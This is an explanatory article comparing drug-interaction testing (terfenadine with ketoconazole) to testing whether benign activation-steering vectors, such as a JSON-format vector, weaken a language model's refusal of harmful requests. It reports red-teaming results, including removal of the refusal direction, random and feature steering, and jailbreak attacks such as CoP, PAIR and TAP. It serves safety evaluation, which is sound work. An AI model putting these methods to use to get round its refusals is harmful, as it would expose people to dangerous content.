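# Drug-Interaction Testing as a Model for Checking Whether Benign Activation Steering Weakens a Language Model's Safety Behaviour

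## Drug interactions, activation steering and refusal: the background

A drug interaction occurs when one drug changes the effect of another in the same patient. Regulators have worked for decades on how to tell whether two medicines that are acceptable separately are also acceptable together. Developers of large language models have begun to face a similar question with activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour while it runs. They add a vector (a list of numbers) to the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text. A vector that does a harmless job well may also make the model answer some dangerous requests that it previously refused.

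The standard example of a dangerous drug interaction is terfenadine, a hay fever medicine sold in the United States as Seldane. Most people could take it without trouble, but taking it with the antifungal drug ketoconazole could cause a fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm. For language models, *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight chat model from Meta. The researchers steered the model with a vector meant to make it write JSON, a common format for structured data, and derived the vector entirely from harmless data about formatting. The share of valid JSON answers rose from 61% to 74%. But when the researchers gave the steered model 400 undisguised harmful requests, the share that got a harmful answer rose from 0% to 11.5%, or 46 requests.

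### The terfenadine case

Terfenadine, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in May 1985, was the first antihistamine on the US market that caused no more drowsiness than a placebo in trials. Like many drugs, it is broken down by metabolising enzymes, proteins that speed up the reactions that turn drugs into other substances, often ones that the body can get rid of more easily. According to *Hoechst Marion Roussel, Inc., and Baker Norton Pharmaceuticals, Inc.; Terfenadine* (1997), the notice in which FDA proposed to withdraw the drug, the enzyme CYP3A4 normally converts nearly all of a swallowed dose into fexofenadine, leaving very little terfenadine in the blood. Fexofenadine accounts for essentially all of the drug's effect on hay fever.

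Ketoconazole inhibits the enzyme CYP3A4, so unconverted terfenadine builds up. At high concentrations, terfenadine blocks potassium channels that the heart muscle needs to reset electrically after each beat. The resulting delay appears on an electrocardiogram as a longer QT interval. It raises the risk of torsades de pointes, a fast rhythm of the heart's lower chambers that can cause fainting and can turn into ventricular fibrillation, which is fatal unless quickly reversed. Certain antibiotics also inhibit CYP3A4, and severe liver disease can impair it without a second drug.

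FDA's teaching material *Ventricular Arrhythmia (Torsades de Pointes) Occurring in Association with Terfenadine Use* summarises a case that Monahan and colleagues published in 1990. A 39-year-old woman had been fainting on and off for two days. She had been prescribed terfenadine, 60 mg twice a day, and the antibiotic cefaclor, and was also treating herself for a yeast infection with ketoconazole, 200 mg twice a day. Her QT interval, corrected for heart rate, was 655 milliseconds; the usual upper limit for women is about 460. FDA states that such events could happen even at the recommended dose of terfenadine.

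The manufacturer sent warning letters to health professionals in 1990, 1992 and 1996, and from 1992 the label carried a boxed warning. Dangerous co-prescribing fell but did not stop, and the interaction-checking software in pharmacies missed some cases. Patients also kept leftover tablets from one allergy season to the next, long after they had heard any warning. Even so, FDA held that terfenadine's benefits outweighed its risks until July 1996, when it approved fexofenadine as a medicine in its own right, which offered patients the benefit without the hazard. The withdrawal took effect on 4 November 1998, according to FDA's *Hoechst Marion Roussel, Inc., and Baker Norton Pharmaceuticals, Inc.; Terfenadine* (1998). The interaction had not changed, so the agency's decision depended partly on what alternatives were available.

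### Precipitant and object, and the two kinds of interaction

The current terms come from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and the drug industry agree on common technical rules. In EMA's *ICH M12 Guideline on drug interaction studies* (2024), the version the European Medicines Agency adopted, the precipitant is the drug that causes an interaction and the object is the drug it affects. Older documents use "perpetrator" and "victim". In the case above, ketoconazole is the precipitant and terfenadine is the object. The roles apply only within a particular pair, and when two drugs affect each other, each is both precipitant and object. The American version, FDA's *M12 Drug Interaction Studies* (2024), became final guidance in August 2024.

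The interaction between terfenadine and ketoconazole is pharmacokinetic, meaning that one drug changes how much of the other is in the body. Such interactions are common partly because many medicines depend on a few enzymes. According to *The Challenges of Predicting Drug-Induced QTc Prolongation in Humans*, six enzymes in the cytochrome P450 family, which includes CYP3A4, metabolise more than 90% of existing drugs. This makes testing for interactions easier, because a drug that inhibits one of the six is likely to cause problems with other drugs that the same enzyme metabolises.

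In a pharmacodynamic interaction, two drugs act on the same bodily function and their effects combine, while their concentrations stay the same. *Molecular Aspects of Geriatric Pharmacotherapy* distinguishes additive effects, which equal the sum of the two drugs' effects, from synergistic effects, which exceed the sum, and antagonistic effects, which are smaller than expected. The usual example of a pharmacodynamic interaction is taking opioid painkillers with benzodiazepines, a class of drugs for anxiety and insomnia. Both slow breathing. They act on different receptors, but *Opioids, Polypharmacy, and Drug Interactions* locates both kinds of receptor on the nerve cells that control breathing.

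FDA (2016) put its strongest warning on the combination, citing a North Carolina study among other evidence. In that study, patients who received both drugs died of overdose at a rate of 7.0 per 10,000 person-years, compared with 0.7 for patients who received opioids alone. A study of this design cannot rule out that patients who received both drugs were already at higher risk, but the drugs' shared effect on breathing is a good reason to think that the combination caused much of the difference.

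M12 covers pharmacokinetic interactions and expressly excludes pharmacodynamic ones. Any comparison with steering has to account for this, because a pharmacokinetic interaction changes how much of a drug is in the bloodstream, and a steering vector does not obviously change the amount of anything.

### How activation steering works

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it writes by repeatedly predicting the next one. Inside the model each token has its own long vector, *h*. The model consists of a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in, so the vector is a running total of everything the layers have contributed so far. This running total is the residual stream. Since the layers themselves work by addition, a developer can add one more term:

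*h′* = *h* + *αv*

Here *v* is the steering vector and *α* is the steering strength, the number that multiplies *v*. Adding the vector changes the computation downstream of the addition, and so changes the probability of each possible next token. It doesn't change the model's weights, the parameters that it learned in training, so the developer can restore the original model by no longer adding the vector.

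The formula doesn't specify which tokens and layers to steer, or how strongly. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) add the same vector at one layer to every token in the user's prompt and the model's reply, except the special tokens that mark the structure of a conversation. They try layers a third, half and two thirds of the way through the model. To make strengths comparable between models, they scale *v* to length 1 and set *α* = *c* · *μ*, where *μ* is the average length of the activation vectors at that layer and *c* runs from 0.25 to 2. At *c* = 0.5 the added term is half as long as a typical activation, which is a large change.

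Developers can get *v* in several ways, and the commonest recipe is difference in means. To build the JSON vector, Xiong and colleagues took queries in pairs, one plain and one with an added instruction to answer in JSON. They ran both through the model, recorded the activations at the last token of each input, subtracted the plain one from the other, and averaged over all *N* pairs:

*v* = (1/*N*) Σ (*xᵢ*⁺ − *xᵢ*)

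Both sides of a pair have the same query topic, so the topic should largely cancel, and averaging leaves whatever the JSON instruction regularly adds. This may include more than formatting. For example, if the model treats a request for structured output as a sign of an ordinary programming task, the vector will also contain that association.

Their method is also unusual in adjusting the steering strength for each token. They scale the vector to length 1, which gives *u*, and compute the inner product ⟨*h*, *u*⟩, which measures how far the token's activation *h* already extends in the direction *u*. They then add *u* multiplied by *z̄* − ⟨*h*, *u*⟩, which brings that value to *z̄*, the average for prompts that ask for JSON.

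A second source of vectors is the sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations. Korznikov and colleagues describe the usual design, in which an encoder turns an activation into a code with far more entries, or units, than the activation has, only a few of them nonzero, and a decoder turns the code back into an approximation of the original. Because so few units can be active at once, a single unit tends to respond to something a person can name, such as Python programming. Each unit, also called a feature, has a column in the decoder's matrix that is a direction in activation space. A developer steers with the feature by adding that column to the residual stream.

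Xiong and colleagues used steering for a different purpose, to make a model less likely to refuse ordinary requests. They paired each of 100 harmless instructions with a short refusal and a short compliant reply, extracted the direction that separates the two kinds of reply, and steered the model toward compliance. This steering is still benign, meaning that it is built from harmless data for a harmless purpose, but it is designed to act on refusal, so a harmful side effect is much less surprising than with a vector for JSON output.

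### Refusal and how researchers measure it

After its first stage of training, a language model can continue all kinds of text but has no particular habit of refusing requests. Developers add this habit through further training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on examples of good replies, including polite refusals of harmful requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they collect judgements about which of several replies is better and adjust the model to make the preferred kind of reply more likely. The resulting safety-tuned model gives a high probability to openings such as "Sorry, I can't" after a harmful request, and a reply that begins this way usually continues as a refusal. Xiong and colleagues adopt a hypothesis from Qi and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that safety training mainly affects these first few tokens.

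Refusal of this kind is a tendency of the same network that writes the JSON, although companies can add separate filters as well. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that adding a single direction, called the refusal direction, to a model's activations makes the model refuse, and removing it makes the model comply.

Two rates describe how well refusal works. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Researchers measure it either on plain requests or on requests combined with a jailbreak, a prompt written to defeat refusal. The results can differ enormously, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing which method was used. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses. Neither rate is enough on its own, because a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of 0% but would be useless.

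Both depend on a judge, which in practice is another model. To measure attack success, Xiong and colleagues use a classifier that checks whether a reply is harmful and relevant to the request. Korznikov and colleagues use a general language model, Qwen3-8B, and found that 94% of the replies it marked as harmful were also harmful by human judgement. They also count incoherent replies as safe. That is reasonable if the aim is to count usable harmful content, but it means that a vector strong enough to make the model incoherent can score as well as one that leaves refusal intact.

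To measure how often models refuse harmless requests, Xiong and colleagues ran 100 prompts from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and used a classifier to detect refusals. Without steering, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 2% of the prompts, Llama-2-7B-Chat 9% and Google's Gemma-7B-it 18%. A developer whose model refuses as often as Gemma has an obvious motive to steer it toward compliance.

### Where steering is in use

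Much of the published work on steering examines what activations encode and how far they control behaviour. Korznikov and colleagues cite studies that steer, for example, factual recall and writing style. In 2025, Chen and colleagues studied "persona vectors", directions for character traits that can be used to monitor a model as well as change it. Some researchers use steering as a form of audit, deliberately pushing a model away from refusal or toward a persona to test how easily its safeguards fail.

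When steering is used in a product, the vector stays on while ordinary people use the model. Steering appeals to providers because it costs far less than retraining and lets them serve customers with different needs from one set of weights. Some of the tools already exist. The interpretability company Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B for this sort of tuning and supplies labels for its features, and Korznikov and colleagues steered a production model through a public API. Xiong and colleagues describe steering by developers as common in deployment, but their experiments use three open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, all small by present standards, and cannot show how many commercial services run with a steering vector.

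### The proposed comparison

The table lists analogies between drug interactions and activation steering. The last column gives the most obvious weakness of each.

| Drug interaction | Steered model | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Object: terfenadine | Safety-tuned model, in particular its refusals | Terfenadine is a product; refusal is one trained behaviour among many in the same network |
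| Precipitant: ketoconazole | Steering vector | Ketoconazole is the same molecule everywhere; a developer computes a vector for a particular model |
| Dose | Steering strength | A milligram is a fixed unit; a strength has meaning only relative to the activations at a layer |
| Harm: dangerous heart rhythm | Harm: a higher attack success rate | The drug injures the patient directly; a harmful answer does damage only if someone acts on it |

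The two cases in the first row also differ in their effect. Ketoconazole makes terfenadine poisonous, whereas a JSON vector weakens a protection. A closer parallel is a precipitant that stops a protective medicine from working. Some drugs do this by speeding up an enzyme instead of blocking it, so that the object leaves the body too fast to work. EMA counts lost efficacy among the possible results of an interaction, alongside adverse effects.

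M12's recommendations cover therapeutic products, mainly small chemical molecules, so they do not apply to steering a language model. Xiong and colleagues recommend a similar approach for steering, though their comparison is with software. They want developers to treat a steering vector as a behavioural "patch", test the model's safety with and without it before release, and test again whenever the vector, the layers or the strength changes.

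## What happens to refusal when benign vectors are added

The case for testing steered models depends on a small group of experiments from 2025 and 2026. Each compares a safety-tuned model with the same model plus a steering vector, but the vectors have different purposes. Weaker refusal of harmful requests is a foreseeable overshoot when a vector is meant to reduce refusal, but not when it is meant to produce JSON output or improve factual accuracy.

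### Vectors for reducing refusal

Xiong and colleagues found their compliance vector, which steers a model away from refusing, using principal component analysis. This method picks out the direction along which a set of activations varies most. They added the vector at nine layers with a steering strength of 1.3. They gave three models the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a public test set, and used HarmBench's classifier to judge the replies.

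They also ran the requests through Composition-of-Principles (CoP), an automated jailbreak in which a language model rewrites a harmful request by combining several persuasive strategies, then revises it based on the replies. The attacker has access only to those replies, not to the steering vector. The table covers the compliance and JSON vectors, and each cell gives the rate before and after steering.

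| Model | Vector | Intended effect | Harmful answers, plain requests | Harmful answers, CoP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Compliance | False refusals 9% → 6% | 0% → 16% | 77% → 94.2% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | JSON | Valid JSON 61% → 74% | 0% → 11.5% | 77% → 88.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Compliance | False refusals 2% → 0% | 2% → 38.5% | 71% → 81.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | JSON | Valid JSON 63% → 69% | 2% → 20% | 71% → 79.5% |
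| Gemma-7B-it | Compliance | False refusals 18% → 1% | 3.2% → 25.5% | 71% → 93.5% |
| Gemma-7B-it | JSON | Valid JSON 69% → 81% | 3.2% → 15.5% | 71% → 90.2% |

The compliance vector did the most damage on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where it raised the number of harmful answers to the 400 plain requests from 8 to 154. It could bring almost no benefit there, because the model already rarely refused harmless prompts. On Gemma-7B-it, the vector nearly eliminated a problem with false refusals, but the model then gave harmful answers to a quarter of the plain requests. GPT-4 also scored the general quality of the models' answers to 100 everyday instructions, and the score rose on all three models. A developer who checked only helpfulness and answer quality would have concluded that the vector was an improvement.

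The choice of steering strength may have made the figures worse. Xiong and colleagues tried five values on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and looked for one that kept answer quality high and the refusal rate low. They call the second measure a harmless refusal rate in their appendix, but the questions came from SorryBench, a set of harmful requests that a safety-minded developer would want the model to refuse. They then used the same strength on the other two models. The 38.5% therefore fairly represents steering by someone who isn't monitoring safety, and a careful developer could probably do better.

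Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), studied what happens when the developer does try to protect refusal of harmful requests. They call steering specific if it changes only the behaviour it is for, and they distinguish three kinds of specificity:

- General specificity means that unrelated abilities, such as fluency and mathematics, stay intact.
- Control specificity means that a closely related behaviour stays intact. Here that behaviour is refusal of plain harmful requests.
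- Robust specificity means that the related behaviour also survives a change in the prompts. Here the change is a jailbreak text in front of the harmful request.

Each effect of steering is the difference Δ = *m*(*M*′) − *m*(*M*), where *M* is the unsteered model, *M*′ is the steered model and *m* is a score on which higher is better. A large negative Δ means that steering has damaged what *m* measures.

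The researchers compared five ways of finding a vector on four open-weight models. One used difference in means, another used the weights of a linear classifier, and two trained the vector directly. For these four methods, the examples of good behaviour included refusals of harmful requests, so that the vector would not push the model towards answering them. The fifth method, partial orthogonalisation, takes the direction for false refusal, removes the part it shares with the direction for justified refusal, and deletes what remains from the model's activations. The researchers chose the steering strength that best separated harmless-sounding from harmful requests on a validation set, so safety influenced the tuning from the start.

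The jailbreak test used 2,500 prompts, made by putting each of 25 jailbreak texts in front of each of 100 harmful requests. Llama Guard 2, Meta's model for detecting harmful content, classified the replies. The results below are for difference in means, with the published safety scores converted into rates of harmful answers. False refusals were measured on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

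| Model | False refusals | Harmful answers, plain requests | Harmful answers, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16% → 8% | 3% → 7% | 45% → 73% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 16% → 6% | 12% → 14% | 40% → 56% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32% → 0% | 5% → 13% | 8% → 23% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 37% → 19% | 8% → 4% | 40% → 56% |

Most of these vectors look acceptable on plain harmful requests. All five methods made Gemma-2-2B 4 percentage points safer on these requests but increased its harmful answers under jailbreak by 10 to 16 points. Resistance to jailbreaks fell by 5 to 30 points in all 20 combinations of model and method. The vectors mostly preserved general abilities. The exception was one of the trained vectors, which lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 62% to 33%.

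Goyal and Daumé attribute the gap between plain and disguised requests to where the prompts lie in activation space. Their vectors push activations from the region where the model refuses towards the region where it complies. A plain harmful request starts deep in the refusing region, so a moderate push leaves it there. A jailbreak text moves the same request close to harmless requests, and the same push can then move it into the complying region. They support this with a plot of activations at one layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, and report similar patterns in the other models. The plot reduces thousands of dimensions to two, so it makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove it.

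A test with plain harmful requests can miss the weakening of refusal caused by a benign vector, just as a trial of terfenadine in people who took no other medicine would have missed most of the drug's danger.

It is less clear why Xiong and colleagues saw so much harm on plain requests when Goyal and Daumé saw so little. The difference may come from the steering strength, which Goyal and Daumé chose taking harmful requests into account. Steering at nine layers at once may also have made the compliance vector more disruptive. The refusals that Goyal and Daumé added to their examples don't explain the difference, because they got similar results without them.

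### Vectors with unrelated purposes

The JSON vector is the clearest test of whether steering for an unrelated purpose can weaken refusal. Xiong and colleagues built it from 400 pairs of prompts and added it to each model at the single layer that gave the most valid JSON. Neither the data nor the tuning involved refusal, yet harmful answers to plain requests rose on all three models, by 11 to 18 percentage points. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, harmful answers increased three times as much as valid JSON did.

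The baseline was the unsteered model, not one prompted for JSON. Some of the increase may therefore come from the format itself, because a model that has begun writing a structured object has less opportunity to open with an apology. For a developer who needs JSON anyway, the relevant figure is how much more harm steering causes than asking for JSON in the prompt.

CoP's success rates were already above 70%, and adding the JSON vector raised them by 8 to 19 percentage points. Whether that is more than two separate effects would produce depends on how one defines the expected total. The researchers also tried two other automated attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat. In PAIR, an attacking model repeatedly rewrites a prompt after reading the replies. TAP extends this by exploring several rewrites at once and dropping the weak ones. The JSON vector raised PAIR's success rate from 10% to 14% and TAP's from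 20% to 26%. These tests used only 50 requests, so the increases amount to two and three requests and could easily be chance. The compliance vector had a larger effect, raising PAIR's rate to 20% and TAP's to 34%.

In the abstract of a later version of the work, for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Xiong and colleagues report that vectors for truthfulness and reasoning also erode safety, but the abstract does not break the results down by purpose. Steering can also make a model safer. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering raised jailbreak success by up to 57% or lowered it by up to 50%, depending on the behaviour the vector targets.

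JSON might have some special connection to refusal. Korznikov and colleagues tested a much wider range of vectors, starting with random ones. They steered each model with each of 1,000 random directions on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a test set with ten categories of harm. Without steering, none of the models gave a harmful answer to any of these requests. They kept the steering weak enough to leave general ability largely intact, and Llama-3.1-8B lost less than 1% of its accuracy on MMLU.

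Random steering made Llama-3.1-8B give harmful answers 4.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 3.8%. The paper summarises the effect as 1–13%, depending on the model and prompt. On Llama, the rate was 13% for requests involving fraud or deception and 0.1% for those involving sexual content or economic harm. Since random directions aren't chosen for any purpose, part of the risk must come from disturbing the model's activations at all. A random vector of equal size would be a useful control in experiments like the one with JSON, to show how much of the harm comes from the benign vector's direction.

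Korznikov and colleagues then steered Llama-3.1-8B with 1,000 features from Goodfire's sparse autoencoder. The average rate of harmful answers was again 4.6%. On a single request for bomb-making instructions, features produced harmful answers 1 to 4 percentage points more often than random directions at the same layer and strength. The comparison across all 100 requests is less controlled, because the researchers added the features at a later layer than the random vectors. In both comparisons, features with readable labels such as "brand identity" were no safer than random vectors.

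Of the 1,000 features, 817 produced a harmful answer to at least one of the 100 requests. This count is high partly because each feature was tested 100 times. If every combination of feature and request had the same independent 4.6% chance of a harmful answer, about 99% of features would fail at least once. The actual share was lower, so the harmful answers are concentrated in some of the features. The judge's mistakes also inflate the count a little. If 6% of its "harmful" verdicts were wrong, as in the human check on random steering, that would be about 280 of roughly 4,600. Even if each wrong verdict had added a different feature to the count, more than half of the 1,000 features would remain.

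When steered with the most harmful feature, the model gave harmful answers to 35 of the 100 requests. Goodfire's label links that feature to modal verbs expressing possibility. Another of the most harmful features was labelled "providing a list of options". Such labels would not lead a reviewer to expect harmful answers.

Features that defeated refusal in one category of harmful request were also often only about as likely as the average feature to defeat it on a random request from another category. A short screening test can therefore pass a feature that fails badly on other kinds of request. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that comprehensive screening is impractical, because a provider would have to test every feature against an ever-growing set of harmful requests. This is a serious problem for a service that lets customers choose among thousands of features. A developer who ships one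 vector has a much easier task, since running a few thousand test prompts on a single configuration takes few resources.

They also steered Llama-3.1-8B with the "brand identity" feature through Goodfire's public interface, at the default settings. They show five harmful requests that the model answered. These examples show that the problem can occur in a real product, but they don't show how often it does. In some replies the model gave a disclaimer and then supplied the harmful content, and in others it presented the content as fiction or as a hypothetical. A monitor that looks only for the wording of a refusal could mistake the disclaimer for a refusal.

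Steering against hallucination can also weaken refusal. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B to reduce intrinsic hallucinations, which are statements that contradict the text the model has been given. The model then answered some harmful requests that it had previously refused. This happened even with conditional steering, which adds the vector only when a prompt's activations are similar enough to a reference direction. However, steering against hallucination usually had few side effects when it worked.

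### Side effects beyond refusal

Siu and colleagues' benchmark checks for side effects in nine areas, one of which is refusal. The others include bias, two kinds of hallucination, reasoning, honesty, moral and political judgement, and social behaviours such as flattering the user. They tested five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using 18 datasets.

They score the intended effect as the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves. With *y* as the score before steering and *y*′ as the score after it, both between 0 and 1:

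effectiveness = average of (*y*′ − *y*) / (1 − *y*) over the target datasets

A model that rises from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to a perfect score, so its effectiveness is 0.5. They call changes in everything else entanglement:

entanglement = √(average of (*y*′ − *y*)² over all other datasets)

Squaring removes the sign, so an improvement counts as much as a decline of the same size. High entanglement therefore means steering had wide effects, which may or may not be harmful.

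The refusal experiments were deliberately adversarial. They removed the refusal direction to test how easily the models could be jailbroken, so their results do not describe benign steering. The two most effective methods use difference in means and delete a direction from the activations instead of adding one. Removing refusal also made the models more likely to flatter users and to prolong conversations unnecessarily. Its effect on moral judgement and on agreement with toxic statements varied by model, from severe deterioration in Llama-3.1-8B to almost none in Qwen-2.5-7B.

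Steering against hallucination and bias is closer to what an ordinary developer might want. The results for hallucination depended heavily on the model. Two of the methods that add a vector improved Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on questions about Wikipedia facts by roughly 50%, while no method helped Gemma-2-2B much. Steering against intrinsic hallucination also changed how often the models agreed with political statements. Relative to their unsteered answers, Gemma-2-2B moved left and Llama-3.1-8B moved right. The largest shifts in the study were 28% to the left and 25% to the right. Such a change would be hard to predict from the vector's purpose, and a developer who had tested only Gemma would have expected the wrong direction on Llama.

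Changing the steering method can change the side effects, even when the model and purpose stay the same. Siu and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B with two different vectors to reduce extrinsic hallucinations, which are claims that neither the given text nor the training data support. The vector taken from the main direction of variation in the activations also reduced intrinsic hallucinations, but the one computed by contrasting multiple-choice answers made intrinsic hallucinations worse. A safety result for "a truthfulness vector" therefore means little unless it also specifies how the developer computed and applied the vector.

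Bias steering never closed more than 20% of the gap to a perfect score, probably because the models already did well on the bias tests. It still changed hallucination rates in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-7B, so a weak intended effect doesn't guarantee weak side effects.

Across all the interventions, social behaviours were the most sensitive, deteriorating by as much as 76%. Reasoning barely changed, with average entanglement below 2%. Many developers rely on reasoning and knowledge tests to check that a modified model still works, but those tests cover the abilities that steering disturbs least.

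The size of the side effects also depended on how the researchers chose the settings. By default, they discarded any combination of layer and strength that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on everyday instructions. Without this filter, steering against hallucination or refusal became more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. Conditional steering usually reduced entanglement again while keeping most of the benefit. It did poorly for bias because the test prompts resembled the everyday instructions used to calibrate the condition, and the steering switched on when it should have stayed off.

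Steering can make a model less useful as well as less safe. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* found that the vectors it tested increased false refusals, whereas a compliance vector is meant to reduce refusals.

### Judges and models

The choice of judge can change these rates greatly. Xiong and colleagues measured refusal on SorryBench with two automated judges. One was a small classifier that detects refusals, and the other was a version of the language model Mistral-7B that SorryBench's creators trained to decide whether a reply complies with a request. The table gives refusal rates on harmful requests, so a drop means the model has become less safe.

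| Model | Judge | Unsteered | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Small classifier | 85% | 79% | 75% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B | 90% | 83% | 86% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Small classifier | 25% | 11% | 23% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B | 86% | 30% | 83% |
| Gemma-7B-it | Small classifier | 85% | 53% | 70% |
| Gemma-7B-it | Mistral-7B | 90% | 68% | 85% |

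Steering reduced refusal in all twelve comparisons according to both judges, but their estimates of the size of the drop differ. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the compliance vector, the drop is 14 points by one judge and 56 by the other. Without steering, the same model refused a quarter of the harmful requests by the first judge's count and most of them by the second's. The small classifier probably misses many of this model's refusals. It also produced the false-refusal rates on harmless prompts, so the 2% for unsteered Llama-3-8B-Instruct may be too low, and the benefit of steering may be larger than it appears.

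The effect of the JSON vector is less certain than the HarmBench results suggest. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it raised harmful answers on HarmBench by 18 points but reduced refusals on SorryBench by only 2 or 3. The two tests use different requests and measure slightly different things, since a reply that doesn't refuse isn't necessarily harmful, but a gap this wide is a reason to quote both figures together.

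Repeated measurements also differ. In an appendix, Xiong and colleagues give a second set of HarmBench figures for the compliance vector on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Harmful answers to plain requests rise from 4% to 36%, close to the main result. Under the CoP attack, they rise from 73% to 93%, an increase of 20 points compared with 10 in the main result. For this model, the increase on plain requests looks reliable, but the size of the increase under attack is uncertain by at least a factor of two.

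The evidence is also limited because most of the results come from open-weight models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024. Larger models also appear to be affected. When Korznikov and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-70B in random directions, at a strength tuned to maximise harmful answers, it gave harmful answers about a quarter of the time. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* reports that effects on jailbreak success grow with model size. Siu and colleagues ranked methods by their trade-off between effectiveness and side effects, and found that the ranking stayed much the same across three sizes of Qwen, from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, though the amounts varied.

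None of these studies steers any of the large commercial models of 2026. Those models have had different safety training, and companies often run separate filters alongside them, so their rates could be much lower or higher. Steering requires access to a model's activations, which normally only the company has if the model is closed, so outside researchers cannot measure the effect unless the company gives them access.

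## When two effects count as an interaction

An interaction is a joint effect that differs from the one predicted from the separate effects. If a patient who is drowsy from an antihistamine also takes a sleeping pill and becomes drowsier, that alone doesn't prove an interaction, because the pill would have caused drowsiness anyway. There is more than one reasonable rule for making the prediction, so the same data can show an interaction under one rule and none under another.

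Researchers need a rule for what counts as an interaction when both agents affect the same outcome by themselves, as when two drugs both slow breathing, or when a steering vector and a jailbreak both produce harmful answers. Pharmacokinetic interactions mostly avoid this problem. For example, ketoconazole puts no terfenadine in the blood by itself, so any change it makes to the terfenadine level counts as an interaction.

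### Addition, Bliss and Loewe

Suppose one agent alone produces the outcome in a share *a* of cases, and another alone produces it in a share *b*. Addition predicts a share of *a* + *b* for the two together. This works for small shares but can give impossible answers for large ones. For example, 60% and 70% add to 130%.

Bliss independence, which dates from 1939, predicts

1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) = *a* + *b* − *ab*

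*An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy* explains Bliss independence with Bliss's own example of two poisons that may attack different vital systems. If one poison kills 30% of a group of insects and the other kills 50%, the second can kill only half of the 70% that survive the first. The expected total is therefore 65%, not the 80% you get by adding the two rates. The rule assumes that an insect that survives one poison is no more or less likely to survive the other.

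Loewe additivity compares doses instead of effects. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the doses in the combination, and let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be the doses at which each drug alone would produce a given effect. The combination should produce that same effect when

*x*₁/*X*₁ + *x*₂/*X*₂ = 1

Loewe additivity assumes that two drugs do the same job, so one can replace part of the other. If 10 mg of one drug or 40 mg of the other is enough to produce a given effect, then 5 mg of the first with 20 mg of the second should also be enough. Loewe requires the whole dose-response curve of each drug, whereas Bliss requires only one measurement of each.

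The best-known argument for Loewe additivity is the sham experiment, in which a researcher unknowingly combines a drug with itself. A drug cannot interact with itself, so a sound rule should not count this combination as an interaction. Loewe additivity meets this requirement by construction, but Bliss independence often does not.

Steering provides a real example, because adding a vector twice at strength 0.5 is the same as adding it once at strength 1. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, steered Llama-3.1-8B with vectors for three traits, including power-seeking. On plain harmful requests, the attack success rate rose by an average of 0.4 percentage points at strength 0.5 and 8.0 points at strength 1. Bliss predicts a rise of only 0.8 points from adding a vector twice at strength 0.5. Under Bliss, these vectors would therefore count as strongly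 synergistic with themselves.

Pharmacologists still disagree about whether this makes one rule better. *The many dimensions of combination therapy* reports that Greco and colleagues used the sham experiment to argue for Loewe in general, but concludes that the two rules complement each other because they assume different things about where drugs act. *Review of Predicting Synergistic Drug Combinations* slightly prefers Loewe as more biologically plausible. At a 1992 conference in Saariselkä, Finland, researchers stopped trying to choose between the rules and agreed only that authors should specify "Bliss synergy" or "Loewe synergy".

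Tang, Wennerberg and Aittokallio (2015), in *What is synergy?*, argue that this agreement did not solve the practical problem. Of the two rules, Loewe generally predicts the larger joint effect when dose-response curves are very steep and the smaller one when they are flat, so the same pair of drugs can be synergistic by one rule and antagonistic by the other. Researchers have also tended to favour whichever rule predicts the smaller effect, since that makes synergy easier to find. Tang and colleagues would call synergy strong only if the observed effect exceeds both predictions. They would call the drugs non-interacting if the observed effect lies between the larger of the two single-drug effects and the lower prediction.

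### The JSON vector combined with a jailbreak

Xiong and colleagues call benign steering a "force multiplier" for jailbreaks, and they use "synergistic vulnerability" for any test that combines the two. They do not calculate the rate that separate effects would produce, but it is easy to calculate from their figures for the JSON vector on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The unsteered model gave no harmful answers to plain requests, so there is no background rate to subtract. The rate of harmful answers was 11.5% with the vector alone, 77% with the CoP attack alone, and 88.75% with both.

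- Addition: 0.115 + 0.77 = 88.5%
- Bliss: 1 − (0.885 × 0.23) = 79.6%

There is no interaction by addition, but there is a synergy of 9 points by Bliss. The vector broke through on 11.5% of the plain requests that the model would otherwise have withstood. Under CoP, it broke through on 47 of the 92 requests that the model would otherwise have withstood, or 51%. Under Bliss, those two shares would be equal if there were no interaction. Loewe doesn't apply because neither the attack nor the vector has a dose-response curve, and the method sets the vector's strength automatically.

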